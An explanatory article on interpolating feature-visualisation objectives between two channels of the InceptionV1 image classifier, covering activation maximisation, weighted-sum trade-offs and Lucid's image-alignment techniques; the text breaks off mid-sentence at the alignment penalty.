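# What interpolating between two neurons shows about feature interaction in vision networks

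## Neurons, channels and images made by optimisation

Feature visualisation is a method for studying neural networks that recognise images. A researcher picks one part of a network, such as a neuron, and a program adjusts an image in small steps until that part responds strongly. To interpolate between two neurons, the researcher makes a row of images, gradually shifting the target from one neuron to the other, and examines the middle images for signs of how the two combine. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) includes rows of this kind. A six-image example in Google Research's short announcement of the paper, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), runs from abstract coloured patterns to lizard eyes.

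### From an image to layers of activations

Those experiments used InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. They built it for a yearly competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It is old and small by current standards, but many later studies of individual units also use it.

InceptionV1 takes in an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network outputs 1,000 scores, one for each category in the competition (Siberian huskies and Eskimo dogs have separate categories). It has 22 layers with weights, which are the numbers set by training.

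Most of these layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter is a block of weights. At every position the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the result by zero if it is negative:

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot p + b)$$

Here $p$ is the patch of input under the filter, $w$ the filter's weights, $b$ the constant and $a$ the activation of one neuron. A neuron is therefore one filter at one position. The neurons that apply the same filter at different positions form a channel. Their activations make up a grid that shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. A layer with 512 filters has 512 channels. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of grids.

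The middle and later layers of InceptionV1 come in modules, each of which runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks their outputs. Researchers usually treat a module as one layer and call it by its label, such as 4a or mixed4a. Layer 4a has a 14 × 14 grid and 512 channels, so it has 196 neurons in each channel and 100,352 in total. In papers in this area, "neuron" often means a whole channel, and "unit" can mean either a neuron or a channel.

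Deeper layers have coarser grids and more channels, and their channels respond to more complex patterns. The sizes in the table below come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the examples come from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which shows every channel in these layers.

| Layer | Grid | Channels | What some of its channels respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | simple textures |
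| 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | more complex textures, still very local |
| 4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | dog eyes, bookshelves, text |
| 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | wheels, palm trees, houses |
| 4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | dog snouts, snake heads |
| 4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | turtle shells, cat fur |
| 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | hard to say: the images are mostly collages |

A feature, in this vocabulary, is a property of images that something in the network responds to, such as the presence of a wheel.

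### Activation space

Layer 4a has one channel that responds to dog eyes and another that responds to bookshelves. Their activations at any position in the grid can be plotted as a point on a plane, with the dog-eye channel on the horizontal axis and the bookshelf channel on the vertical axis. This plane is the activation space of the two channels. A patch with a dog's eye might land at (3, 0), a patch of bookshelf at (0, 2), and a patch that activates both channels at (3, 2).

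Each channel is one axis of the space. As a vector, the dog-eye channel is (1, 0) and the bookshelf channel is (0, 1). Combinations of the two are also vectors. For instance, (0.6, 0.8) points between the axes, somewhat closer to the bookshelf channel. We find how far a patch lies along that direction by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. For the patch at (3, 2), this gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. A direction can have negative coordinates, although activations cannot. For example, the direction (1, −1) measures how far the dog-eye activation exceeds the bookshelf activation.

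Layer 4a as a whole works the same way, with 512 axes instead of two. One image gives 196 points in this space, one for each grid position, or a single point if we average each channel over the grid. *Feature Visualization* treats both single units and combinations of units as vectors in this space, and a program can optimise an image for either.

### The optimisation loop

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the idea under the name "activation maximization". For a channel $c$ whose grid has $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the quantity to raise is the channel's mean activation,

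$$A_c(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} a_c(i,j;x),$$

where $x$ is the image and $a_c(i,j;x)$ the activation of the neuron in row $i$ and column $j$. The goal is the image that makes this mean as large as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x A_c(x)$$

No one can solve this equation directly for a network of any depth, so a program approaches a solution in steps:

1. Fill the image with random noise.
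2. Run the image through the network and compute $A_c(x)$.
3. Compute the gradient of $A_c$ with respect to the image. The gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and each number gives the rate at which the mean activation would rise if that value went up slightly.
4. Change every colour value a little in the direction that its gradient indicates: $x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla_x A_c(x_k)$, where $k$ counts the steps and $\eta$ is a small number that sets their size.
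5. Go back to step 2 with the new image, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or once the activation hardly rises any more.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that the calculation closely resembles the one that trains a network. Feature visualisation adjusts the image instead of the weights, which stay fixed. The basic loop has changed little since 2009. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) still used it in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, running 1,000 rounds on three newer convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, which has a different design.

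Erhan and colleagues worked with much smaller, non-convolutional networks, using 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They also held the overall magnitude of the image fixed. Without such a limit, a program could raise many activations by increasing the contrast, since a unit in the first layer computes a linear function of the image before any cut-off. From nine random starting points, they mostly arrived at the same pattern for a given unit. This surprised them, because the optimisation climbs to a nearby peak in activation, which may not be the highest, so different starting points could lead to different patterns.

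The same loop works for a single neuron if its activation replaces the channel's mean. The pattern then appears in the part of the image that feeds into that neuron. With the channel objective, the pattern tends to repeat across the whole image because every position counts towards the mean. Most images in *Feature Visualization* come from the channel objective, including those in the interpolation sequences.

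### Why the bare loop produces noise

In this basic form, the loop usually produces an image in which a person can recognise little or nothing. The activation rises, but the image fills with high-frequency noise, meaning colour and brightness that change sharply from one pixel to the next. Nguyen and colleagues give an example from CaffeNet, another image classifier. Optimising an image for the network's "bell pepper" output produced one that the network classified as a bell pepper, though no person would.

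The noise comes partly from the objective, which leaves 150,528 numbers free and rewards only a higher activation, so nothing in it favours an image that a camera could have taken. Zhu and Cangelosi connect the noise with the known sensitivity of networks to faint, fine-grained changes in their input. Adversarial examples rely on the same sensitivity. They are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer.

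The gradient also carries a fine pattern. InceptionV1's first layer moves its 7 × 7 filters two pixels at a time, so a pixel away from the border falls under 9, 12 or 16 positions of each filter, depending on whether its row and column are odd or even. Pixels that feed more neurons tend to collect larger gradients, so a checkerboard builds up in the image over the optimisation steps. *Feature Visualization* identifies this effect and a similar one from pooling (layers that merge neighbouring activations into one) as an important part of the cause of the noise. Its authors add that they do not fully understand it.

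Three kinds of remedy are in common use:

- Frequency penalties lower the score of an image for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also discourages real edges.
- Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes go on raising the activation.
- Image priors push the image towards the look of natural ones, in the strongest case by means of a second network that has learned to generate realistic pictures.

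With a penalty, the program looks for the image that maximises $A_c(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $R(x)$ measures how noisy or unnatural the image is and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. *SALVE* (2025), a method for controlling networks through their internal features, still combines a smoothness penalty with random transformations, while *VITAL* (2025) aligns optimised images with the statistics of real ones.

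All of these remedies change which image the optimisation produces, so the result reflects the remedy as well as the channel. Nguyen and colleagues warn that, with a powerful prior, it can be unclear whether a visible detail comes from the network under study or from the prior.

### Optimised images and dataset examples

A researcher can search for images instead of making them, by running a large collection of photographs through the network and keeping those that activate the unit most. These photographs are called the unit's dataset examples.

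Photographs are real images, and a search through them can find weak responses as well as strong ones. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied channels in layer 3b that respond to curves. The photographs with the strongest activations contained clean curves at the expected angle, and those with moderate activations contained flawed or slightly rotated ones. This gradual decline is good evidence that the channels respond to curves, and a single optimised image could not provide it.

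Photographs that activate a unit also show things that merely accompany the feature it responds to. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch. We can't tell from the picture alone whether the bird or the branch activates it. The top nine images, which are the ones usually displayed, may also cover only one of several kinds of thing that activate the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that when strong activations are rare, images selected by an activation cut-off cluster just above it, so a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them.

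Optimised images are better than dataset examples at separating what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. Optimisation starts from noise and adds things only because they raise the activation, so Olah and colleagues take the result as evidence of a causal link, although the methods used to reduce noise also shape the image. A single optimised image can hide inputs that activate the neuron less strongly, as well as other patterns that would have worked equally well. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of channel 143 of layer 4a. A single optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, as if the channel responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When several images were optimised to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to fur texture instead. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this,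 and included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

Experiments on which kind of image helps people more have not favoured optimisation. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people reference images for a channel of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. People chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised references and 92% with natural ones; guessing would give 50%. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tried a task closer to what optimised images are supposed to be good for. They made two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different area, and asked which version activated the channel more. Accuracy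 was 68% with optimised references, 66% to 67% with alternatives that included natural photographs, and 60% with no references.

Both experiments asked about photographs, which probably favours natural reference images. Even so, the patch task depends on finding the part of the picture that causes the activation, and optimised images at best matched natural ones there. Both experiments also used the method of *Feature Visualization* with the channel objective, so the results apply directly to the kind of image that interpolation produces. A modest view of such images seems right. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), by Olah and colleagues, compares a feature visualisation to a variable name in a computer program, which is a more meaningful label than a number but isn't meant to capture everything the unit does.

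Optimisation has an advantage over search for studying combinations of channels, because a collection of photographs may contain none that strongly activates two given channels at once. A program can optimise an image for any differentiable objective, including a weighted sum of the two channels.

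## What is interpolated between two neurons

For the images in an interpolation sequence, *Feature Visualization* defines the objective as a linear interpolation between the objectives of the two channels. Let $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$ be the channels' mean activations, defined like $A_c(x)$ above, and let the interpolation weight $t$ lie between 0 and 1. For each $t$, the program looks for the image

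$$x_t = \arg\max_x\,\big[(1-t)\,a_1(x) + t\,a_2(x)\big].$$

At $t = 0$ this is the ordinary feature visualisation of the first channel, and at $t = 1$ it is that of the second. A row of six images in equal steps has $t$ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the middle four are the intermediate images. In this formula each image is independent of its neighbours, but the published sequences also use a small extra term that helps objects line up from one image to the next. We can ignore that term here.

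The optimisation loop changes only in its gradient, which becomes the weighted sum $(1-t)\nabla a_1 + t\,\nabla a_2$. At $t = 0.25$, each step combines three parts of the first channel's gradient with one part of the second's. The loop converges when the two weighted gradients cancel. At that point, any slight change to the image that raises one activation lowers the other enough to offset the gain.

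### A direction between two axes

Averaging each channel over the grid turns an image into a single point in activation space. Apart from a constant factor, the objective measures how far this point lies along the vector $(1-t,\; t)$. As $t$ rises from 0 to 1, the tip of this vector moves in a straight line from (1, 0) on the first channel's axis to (0, 1) on the second's. The vector's angle to the first axis is 18° at $t = 0.25$, 45° at $t = 0.5$ and 72° at $t = 0.75$. So an intermediate image is an ordinary feature visualisation of a direction between the two axes.

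Adding two channels without weights gives the direction at 45°, the same direction as averaging them, since halving every score doesn't change which image scores highest. *Feature Visualization* adds a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and gets a black-and-white mosaic, which is the image for $t = 0.5$.

If both channels are in layer 4a, the layer's other 510 channels have weight zero. An image can activate them to any degree without affecting its score.

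The vector also gets shorter towards the middle, from a length of 1 at either end to 0.71 at $t = 0.5$. Its length doesn't affect which image maximizes the weighted sum alone, but it matters if the program also subtracts a penalty $\lambda R(x)$ for noise. If $\lambda$ stays the same, the penalty counts about 1.4 times as much at $t = 0.5$ as at the ends, relative to the activation along the direction. This could cause some of the change in texture along a row.

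### Other kinds of interpolation

Several other techniques also produce a series of steps between two images or two sets of activations. They differ in what they interpolate.

| Technique | What changes in equal steps | How an intermediate image arises |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolating objectives | the weights of the two channels | a new optimisation for each $t$ |
| Fading | the share of each end image in every pixel | averaging the two end images |
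| Interpolating latent codes | the list of numbers that a generator turns into an image | one run of the generator |
| Interpolating measured activations | a layer's activations, from those for one photograph to those for another | none arises |
| Joining two inputs by a path | the position on a path between two images of one class | averaging, by way of an optimised image in the middle |

Halfway through a fade, both end images are visible at half strength, regardless of the network. A fade can also supply starting points for optimisation. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes making eight faded images between two photographs of different kinds and running activation maximisation from each, to test whether the results would mix the two kinds or show only one. The starting image changed while the objective stayed the same. Even when the optimisation started from an unfaded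 photograph of an ostrich, it completely redrew the main subject.

*Feature Visualization* compares interpolating between neurons with interpolating between latent codes, and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) repeats the comparison. A generator is a network trained to turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. Averaging two codes usually gives another realistic picture. The results can look like an interpolation between channels, but the process involves no classifier and no score to maximise. Researchers can also combine the two techniques. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) optimised a generator's code instead of the pixels, so that its picture would activate a chosen neuron in a classifier. The generator acts as an image prior, and the objective could still be a weighted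 sum of two neurons' activations.

Interpolating between measured activations mixes them without any optimisation. This can help describe how a network arranges real images. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), for example, treats activations in the vision model DINOv2 as sums of such mixtures.

The technique most easily confused with interpolating objectives is the last one in the table, because it also optimises images. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to GoogLeNet as follows:

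1. Take two photographs, A and C, that the network assigns to the same class with near certainty.
2. Fade A into C in 1,000 steps, and find the point B with the highest loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class.
3. Optimise B for 1,024 rounds to lower its loss, allowing only changes at right angles to the line from A to C. Penalties keep the result, B′, close to B and free of noise.
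4. Fade from A to B′, and then from B′ to C.

The plain fade usually crosses a loss barrier. In 5,000 pairs of photographs, the median peak loss was 1.79, which means a probability of about 17% for the right class. On the path through B′, the loss stayed below 0.001, which keeps that probability above 99.9%. The largest difference between B′ and B in any pixel was 1% to 5% of the largest pixel value, so the two were nearly indistinguishable.

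Only the image changes along such a path, while the class stays fixed, so the path can't show how two features combine. Vrabel and colleagues found a low-loss path between every pair of inputs they tested, including an optimised image that partly resembled a golf ball and another that contained only high-frequency patterns. They also found such paths in an untrained network, and they conjecture that this connectivity is a general property of very high-dimensional spaces. If high-scoring images are this easy to join, a gradual change from one image to the next is weak evidence that the network relates what they show.

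### What the weight does to the activations

The value of $t$ only sets how much $a_2$ must rise to offset a drop in $a_1$. At $t = 0.2$, for instance, a drop of 1 in $a_1$ lowers the score by 0.8, so the score increases overall only if $a_2$ rises by more than 4. The resulting activations also depend on which pairs of values images can produce, so $t = 0.5$ does not mean that both channels are half active.

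We can plot every possible image as a point, with $a_1$ on the horizontal axis and $a_2$ on the vertical one. The upper right edge of this set is the trade-off curve, or Pareto front, where neither activation can rise unless the other falls. Points with equal scores lie on a straight line with slope $-(1-t)/t$. If we slide this line outwards, the last point it touches is the image with the highest score. Changing $t$ tilts the line and so moves the point of contact.

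The three examples below use invented trade-off curves, chosen because the answers are easy to compute.

In the first, the rounded curve, the attainable pairs satisfy $a_1^2 + a_2^2 \le 1$. The line then touches a circle, and the point of contact lies in the direction of the weights:

$$(a_1, a_2) = \frac{(1-t,\; t)}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2 + t^2}}$$

At $t = 0.5$ this is (0.71, 0.71). Each channel reaches 71% of its maximum, and the image really does activate both.

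In the second, the hollow curve, the attainable pairs satisfy $\sqrt{a_1} + \sqrt{a_2} \le 1$. Each channel can again reach 1 alone, but activating one sharply limits the other, and the best even mixture is (0.25, 0.25). At $t = 0.5$ this mixture scores 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25, the lowest score on the curve, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 0.5. For every $t$ below 0.5 the best image is the first channel's own, and for every $t$ above 0.5 it is the second's. The result therefore jumps at 0.5 without showing a mixture, although images that activate both channels exist.

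In the third example, the first channel can reach 10 and the second only 1, with $(a_1/10)^2 + a_2^2 \le 1$. Dividing each activation by its channel's maximum gives the rounded curve again, but the objective uses the raw activations, so at $t = 0.5$ the first channel reaches about 99.5% of its maximum and the second only 10%. The two percentages are equal when $10(1-t) = t$, which gives $t = 10/11$, or about 0.91.

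The next table shows what a row of six images would contain in each case. Each pair of numbers gives the activations of the first and second channels, each as a share of that channel's own maximum.

| $t$ | Rounded curve | Hollow curve | Unequal scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| 0.2 | 97%, 24% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 2% |
| 0.4 | 83%, 55% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 7% |
| 0.6 | 55%, 83% | 0%, 100% | 99%, 15% |
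| 0.8 | 24%, 97% | 0%, 100% | 93%, 37% |
| 1 | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |

When the scales are unequal, nearly all the change happens between the last two images. The spacing of $t$ has skipped the range where the two features are balanced, so the second feature may seem to appear suddenly. The hollow curve also produces a sudden change, but finer spacing would not help in that case. Researchers can tell the two cases apart more easily if they record both activations for every image, as shares of the values at the ends of the row.

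Nguyen and colleagues saw this kind of imbalance in their experiments with a generator. When they simply added a second neuron to the objective, one neuron often dominated. In their example, a "bell pepper" neuron is easier to activate than a "candle" neuron, so the image shows a bell pepper and no candles. Either unequal scales or a hollow curve could produce this, and we can't tell which from the finished image alone.

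### Where weighted sums fall short

Engineers know the problem with the hollow curve from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with competing goals. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explain geometrically why weighted sums reach every part of a trade-off curve only if the curve is convex. When the aim is to raise both quantities, the curve must therefore bulge outwards. A straight line sliding in from outside touches the bulges first and never reaches the bottom of a dent.

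*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) sets out the standard theorems. If both weights are positive, the best image for a weighted sum always lies on the trade-off curve. Conversely, every point on the curve is the best for some choice of weights if the attainable pairs, together with all pairs that are worse, form a convex set. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nothing guarantees convexity for the activations of a deep network, which are not simple functions of the pixels.

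Das and Dennis also discuss a drawback that affects convex curves. Equal steps in the weights often give very uneven steps along the curve, because each weight corresponds to a slope and not to a position. The effect is mild on the rounded curve, where six values of $t$ give neighbouring points that are 14° apart near the ends of the arc and 23° apart in the middle. It is strong on the curve with unequal scales.

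These results concern the best possible image, but gradient ascent finds only a nearby peak. De Weer and Deckers (2026) point out in *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* that a weighted sum can still reach the dents in a curve if the solver finds only local optima. In their field, the design of load-bearing structures, the overall curve is made up of shorter curves, each for designs with a certain number of holes. Dents form where two of these shorter curves cross.

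Something similar could happen with images. If blends of two features form a separate family, and small changes can't turn a blend into a pure image without lowering the score on the way, the loop could stop at a blend even though a pure image would score higher. Without such a family, it could move to the lower-scoring pure image. On the hollow curve at $t = 0.4$, an image that starts at (0.09, 0.49) would move towards (0, 1), which scores 0.4, and miss (1, 0), which scores 0.6. So the loop can find a mixture at $t = 0.5$ even if the curve doesn't bulge outwards, and it can fail to find one even if some images activate both channels. Repeating the optimisation from different noise is an easy way to find out how much the result depends on the start.

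The channel objective averages over the whole image, so the first channel's pattern could fill one part of the image and the second's the rest, like a collage. If the second pattern takes up a share $s$ of the area, the activations are roughly $(1-s)$ and $s$ times their maxima. In the plot, these collages lie on the straight line between the two pure images, so they would fill in the dent of the hollow curve. The jump would remain, because every collage ties with the two pure images at $t = 0.5$ and scores lower than one of them at any other $t$.

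### Rescaling the channels and fixing a level

The simplest remedy for unequal scales is to divide each activation by its maximum, $m_1$ or $m_2$, before weighting:

$$(1-t)\,\frac{a_1(x)}{m_1} + t\,\frac{a_2(x)}{m_2}$$

This turns the third example into the first, so $t = 0.5$ gives 71% of each maximum. The two end images already provide estimates of $m_1$ and $m_2$. Scaling by typical activations on photographs would also be reasonable, but it could move the halfway point.

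Rescaling only changes the spacing of the sequence, because dividing the weights by constants is equivalent to choosing another $t$. In the third example, the rescaled midpoint is the same image that the original objective gives at $t \approx 0.91$. Rescaling therefore can't produce a mixture that the original objective would miss for every $t$, and it doesn't change the hollow curve.

Setting a minimum level for one channel solves that problem. The program maximises $a_2(x)$ among images with $a_1(x) \ge c$, and a researcher varies $c$ instead of $t$. On the hollow curve, $c = 0.25$ gives the even mixture (0.25, 0.25). De Weer and colleagues state the general result that setting $c$ to the value of $a_1$ at any point on the trade-off curve yields that point.

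Useful values of $c$ run from the first channel's activation in the second channel's own image up to the first channel's maximum. If $c$ exceeds that maximum, no image qualifies. If the second channel's own image already activates the first channel to 0.3, any $c$ below 0.3 changes nothing. The loop also needs a way to enforce the limit, such as a penalty that grows as $a_1$ falls further below $c$.

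De Weer and colleagues compare both methods with the Pascoletti-Serafini method, which improves all the objectives together, starting from a reference point. For two channels, a simple version maximises the smaller of $a_1/m_1$ and $a_2/m_2$. It gives (0.25, 0.25) on the hollow curve and (7.1, 0.71) with unequal scales, so the shares are equal in both cases. It also avoids setting levels that no image can reach. In tests on structural designs, De Weer and colleagues found that the Pascoletti-Serafini method handled dents and gaps in the curve well, where the other two methods could leave points bunched together or widely spaced.

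Nguyen and colleagues used a related solution for their bell peppers and candles. They added the two activations and subtracted a penalty for the difference between them. This produced images that combined the objects, such as a brambling (a kind of finch) sitting on a dining table. The penalty compares raw activations, which is reasonable for two outputs of one classifier but less so for channels with very different ranges. In the example with unequal scales, a penalty strong enough to make the activations equal would set both to about 0.995. The second channel would then be close to its maximum and the first at only 10% of its own, reversing the original imbalance.

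## How the sequence of images is produced and aligned

The researchers behind *Feature Visualization* released their code as an open-source library called Lucid. A worked example for the library interpolates between channels 476 and 460 of layer 4a, which on their own produce painting-like patterns and eyes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Create five images of 128 × 128 pixels from faint random noise.
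2. Give channel 476 the weights 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 in the five images, and channel 460 the weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
3. Run all five images through InceptionV1 and compute the mean activation of both channels in each image.
4. Multiply each mean by its weight and add up the ten products.
5. Compute the gradient of this total and change all five images slightly to raise it.
6. Return to step 3, and stop after 512 rounds.

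All five images contribute to one total, but each affects only its own two products, so its gradient doesn't depend on the other four. The procedure therefore amounts to five separate optimisations run at the same time.

The code reads both channels just before the network replaces negative values with zero. After that replacement, an inactive neuron has a gradient of zero, which gives the program no information about how to activate it. Reading the earlier value avoids this problem but slightly changes the trade-off between the channels. An image that drives channel 460 far below zero now gets a lower score, whereas after the replacement the channel would contribute zero. Channel 460 can therefore shape an intermediate image even where it is inactive.

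Lucent, a version of Lucid for the machine-learning library PyTorch, has a built-in function for the weighted sum. The function also accepts two channels from different layers, but the objective then no longer corresponds to a direction in the activation space of a single layer.

### From waves to pixels

In step 5, the optimiser changes a set of numbers, called the parameterisation, from which the program computes the pixels, rather than changing the pixels directly. Lucid treats an image as a sum of waves, called its Fourier representation. Coarse waves make up large areas of light and dark, and fine waves make up sharp edges and texture. Each wave has a complex number $z$ that sets its strength and position.

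The code by ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, which adapts parts of Lucid, shows the calculation:

$$x = \sigma\big(C\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)\big)$$

The program multiplies each $z$ by a scale $w$, and the inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds up the waves. The matrix $C$ turns the result into red, green and blue values. The function $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ then maps every value to between 0 and 1, so that the colours are valid.

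The scale is $w = 1/f$, where $f$ is the wave's frequency in cycles per pixel. In an image 128 pixels wide, the coarsest wave has a frequency of 1/128 and the finest wave along a row has a frequency of 1/2. Their scales are 128 and 2, so the same change in $z$ alters the coarsest wave 64 times as much as the finest.

*Feature Visualization* used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each number separately, so all the waves' numbers change by similar amounts in each step, whether their gradients are large or small. With this scaling, coarse shapes therefore form quickly while fine noise builds up slowly.

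The matrix $C$ does something similar for colour. In photographs, red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together, because bright areas are high in all three. The optimiser therefore adjusts brightness, red-blue contrast and green-magenta contrast. With the values in ryanholbrook's code, a step in brightness changes the image about four times as much as an equal step in red-blue contrast, and about seven times as much as one in green-magenta contrast. This should make noise in vivid colours less likely.

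Changing the parameterisation in this way affects which of the many local peaks the optimisation finds, because it enlarges some peaks' basins of attraction (the sets of starting points that lead to them) and shrinks others. The best images stay the same, since the program can still reach practically any image.

It is unclear how much of the Fourier parameterisation's benefit is just speed. *Feature Visualization* reports that ordinary gradient descent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that it was slow and had not converged. However, the Fourier parameterisation still seemed to reduce fine noise with all other remedies switched off, which would mean it also favours smoother peaks.

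### Random transformations and the number of steps

The program also applies the random transformations mentioned earlier before each step. For the images in *Feature Visualization*, it used these operations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
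5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The researchers ran Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. The worked example uses 512 steps to save time, which makes its images less saturated. Two published rows may therefore differ in saturation only because one optimisation ran for longer.

### Why separate runs don't line up

The channel objective averages over all positions, and the same filter applies at each one. If we shift an entire pattern by 16 pixels, which is one cell of layer 4a's grid, the mean activation hardly changes except near the edges. An image of 128 × 128 pixels has 8 × 8 = 64 such positions, and the random transformations make smaller shifts nearly equivalent too. Changing the spacing or angle of a pattern's elements also lowers the objective only slightly.

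Very many layouts have nearly the same score, and the starting noise largely determines which one appears, even when the objective stays the same. The developers of Lucid optimised five images for channel 460 alone, with stronger starting noise than usual, and got five different layouts.

In an interpolation sequence, these accidental differences hide the effect of $t$. An eye may be at the top left of one image and at the bottom right of the next, so we can't tell which part of the first image corresponds to which part of the second. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* points out that the differences in layout are much larger than those caused by the slightly different objectives.

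### Sharing part of the image

The remedy in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* is to compute each image from one part of its own and one part that all the images share:

$$x_i = \sigma\big(P^{\,i}_{\text{unique}} + P_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

The unique part has full resolution, and the shared part is usually at a lower resolution. The optimiser updates both. The shared part's gradient is the sum of the gradients from all the images, so a coarse shape that raises the score in most of them forms in the same place in every image.

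The article explains the effect with a toy problem. Two numbers, $x$ and $y$, stand for two images, and the program tries to minimise the same function for both:

$$L(z) = (z^2-1)^2$$

This function is zero at $z = 1$ and $z = -1$, which represent two equally good layouts. The "images" are aligned if both numbers end up with the same sign.

Suppose $x$ starts at 0.5 and $y$ at −0.1. The slope is $L'(z) = 4z(z^2-1)$, which is −1.5 at $x$ and 0.396 at $y$. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so $x$ rises to 1 and $y$ falls to −1. The results are unaligned, even though $y$ started close to the boundary at zero.

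Now let $x = u + s$ and $y = v + s$, where $s$ is the shared part. The slope for $s$ is the sum of the other two, −1.5 + 0.396 = −1.104. For a step size $\eta$, the first step changes $x$ and $y$ by

$$\Delta x = -\eta\,(2\cdot(-1.5) + 0.396) = 2.604\,\eta,$$

$$\Delta y = -\eta\,(2\cdot 0.396 - 1.5) = 0.708\,\eta.$$

This time $y$ increases, because the pull from $x$ through the shared part is stronger than the pull from $y$'s own slope. With $\eta = 0.05$, the first three steps take $y$ from −0.1 to −0.065, −0.014 and 0.043. Once $y$ is positive, its own slope also pushes it up, and both $x$ and $y$ reach 1.

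The steeper slope determines the common sign. Both numbers end at −1 if they start at 0.1 and −0.5. If they start at 0.5 and −0.5, the slopes cancel in $s$, and the numbers go to opposite sides as they would without sharing. Sharing therefore makes alignment more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Near zero the slope is about $-4z$, so without sharing, the sum $x+y$ and the difference $x-y$ both grow at a rate of 4. Sharing raises the sum's rate to 12 and leaves the difference's rate at 4. In general, for $n$ images with one shared part, plain gradient descent moves what the images have in common $n+1$ times as fast as it would without sharing, or seven times as fast for six images, and the speed of their differences doesn't change. Adam rescales the steps, so the factor will be different in practice, but sharing still favours common structure.

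### What a row of six images shares

The aligned version of Lucid's example has six images. Their shared part is the sum of six layers of detail. The program smoothly enlarges each layer to 128 × 128 pixels before adding it.

| Resolution | Versions | How the images use it | Numbers to optimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1 | the same in all six images | 12,288 |
| 32 × 32 | 1 | the same in all six images | 3,072 |
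| 16 × 16 | 1 | the same in all six images | 768 |
| 16 × 16 | 2 | one for each end of the row, blended in between | 1,536 |
| 8 × 8 | 1 | the same in all six images | 192 |
| 8 × 8 | 2 | one for each end of the row, blended in between | 384 |

The shared parts add up to 18,240 numbers, compared with about 295,000 for the six unique parts. The shared parts are only 6% of the total, but they control the coarse shapes and colours that a viewer uses to match one image with the next.

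Each of the two blended parts has one coarse picture for the first end of the row and another for the second, and the images in between get mixtures of the two. This builds a fade between coarse shapes into the sequence, which affects how to interpret the images. The unique parts can cancel the fade, because each can represent any image, but they will do so only where that raises the score.

If all six images shared everything, they would be identical, whatever their weights. The weights for each channel add up to 3 across the row, so the total score would be $3a_1 + 3a_2$, and the program would make the image for $t = 0.5$ six times. Something similar probably happens early in a normal run, when all six images are still nearly grey and their gradients for the fully shared parts add up to roughly the gradient of the even mixture. The common layout may therefore suit the mixture best, and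 the images at the ends may differ from those the same channels produce alone.

### The alignment penalty

Sharing leaves some misalignment, so Lucid's example adds a penalty on differences between neighbouring images. For a row of images $x_i$ with weights $t_i$, the program then maximises

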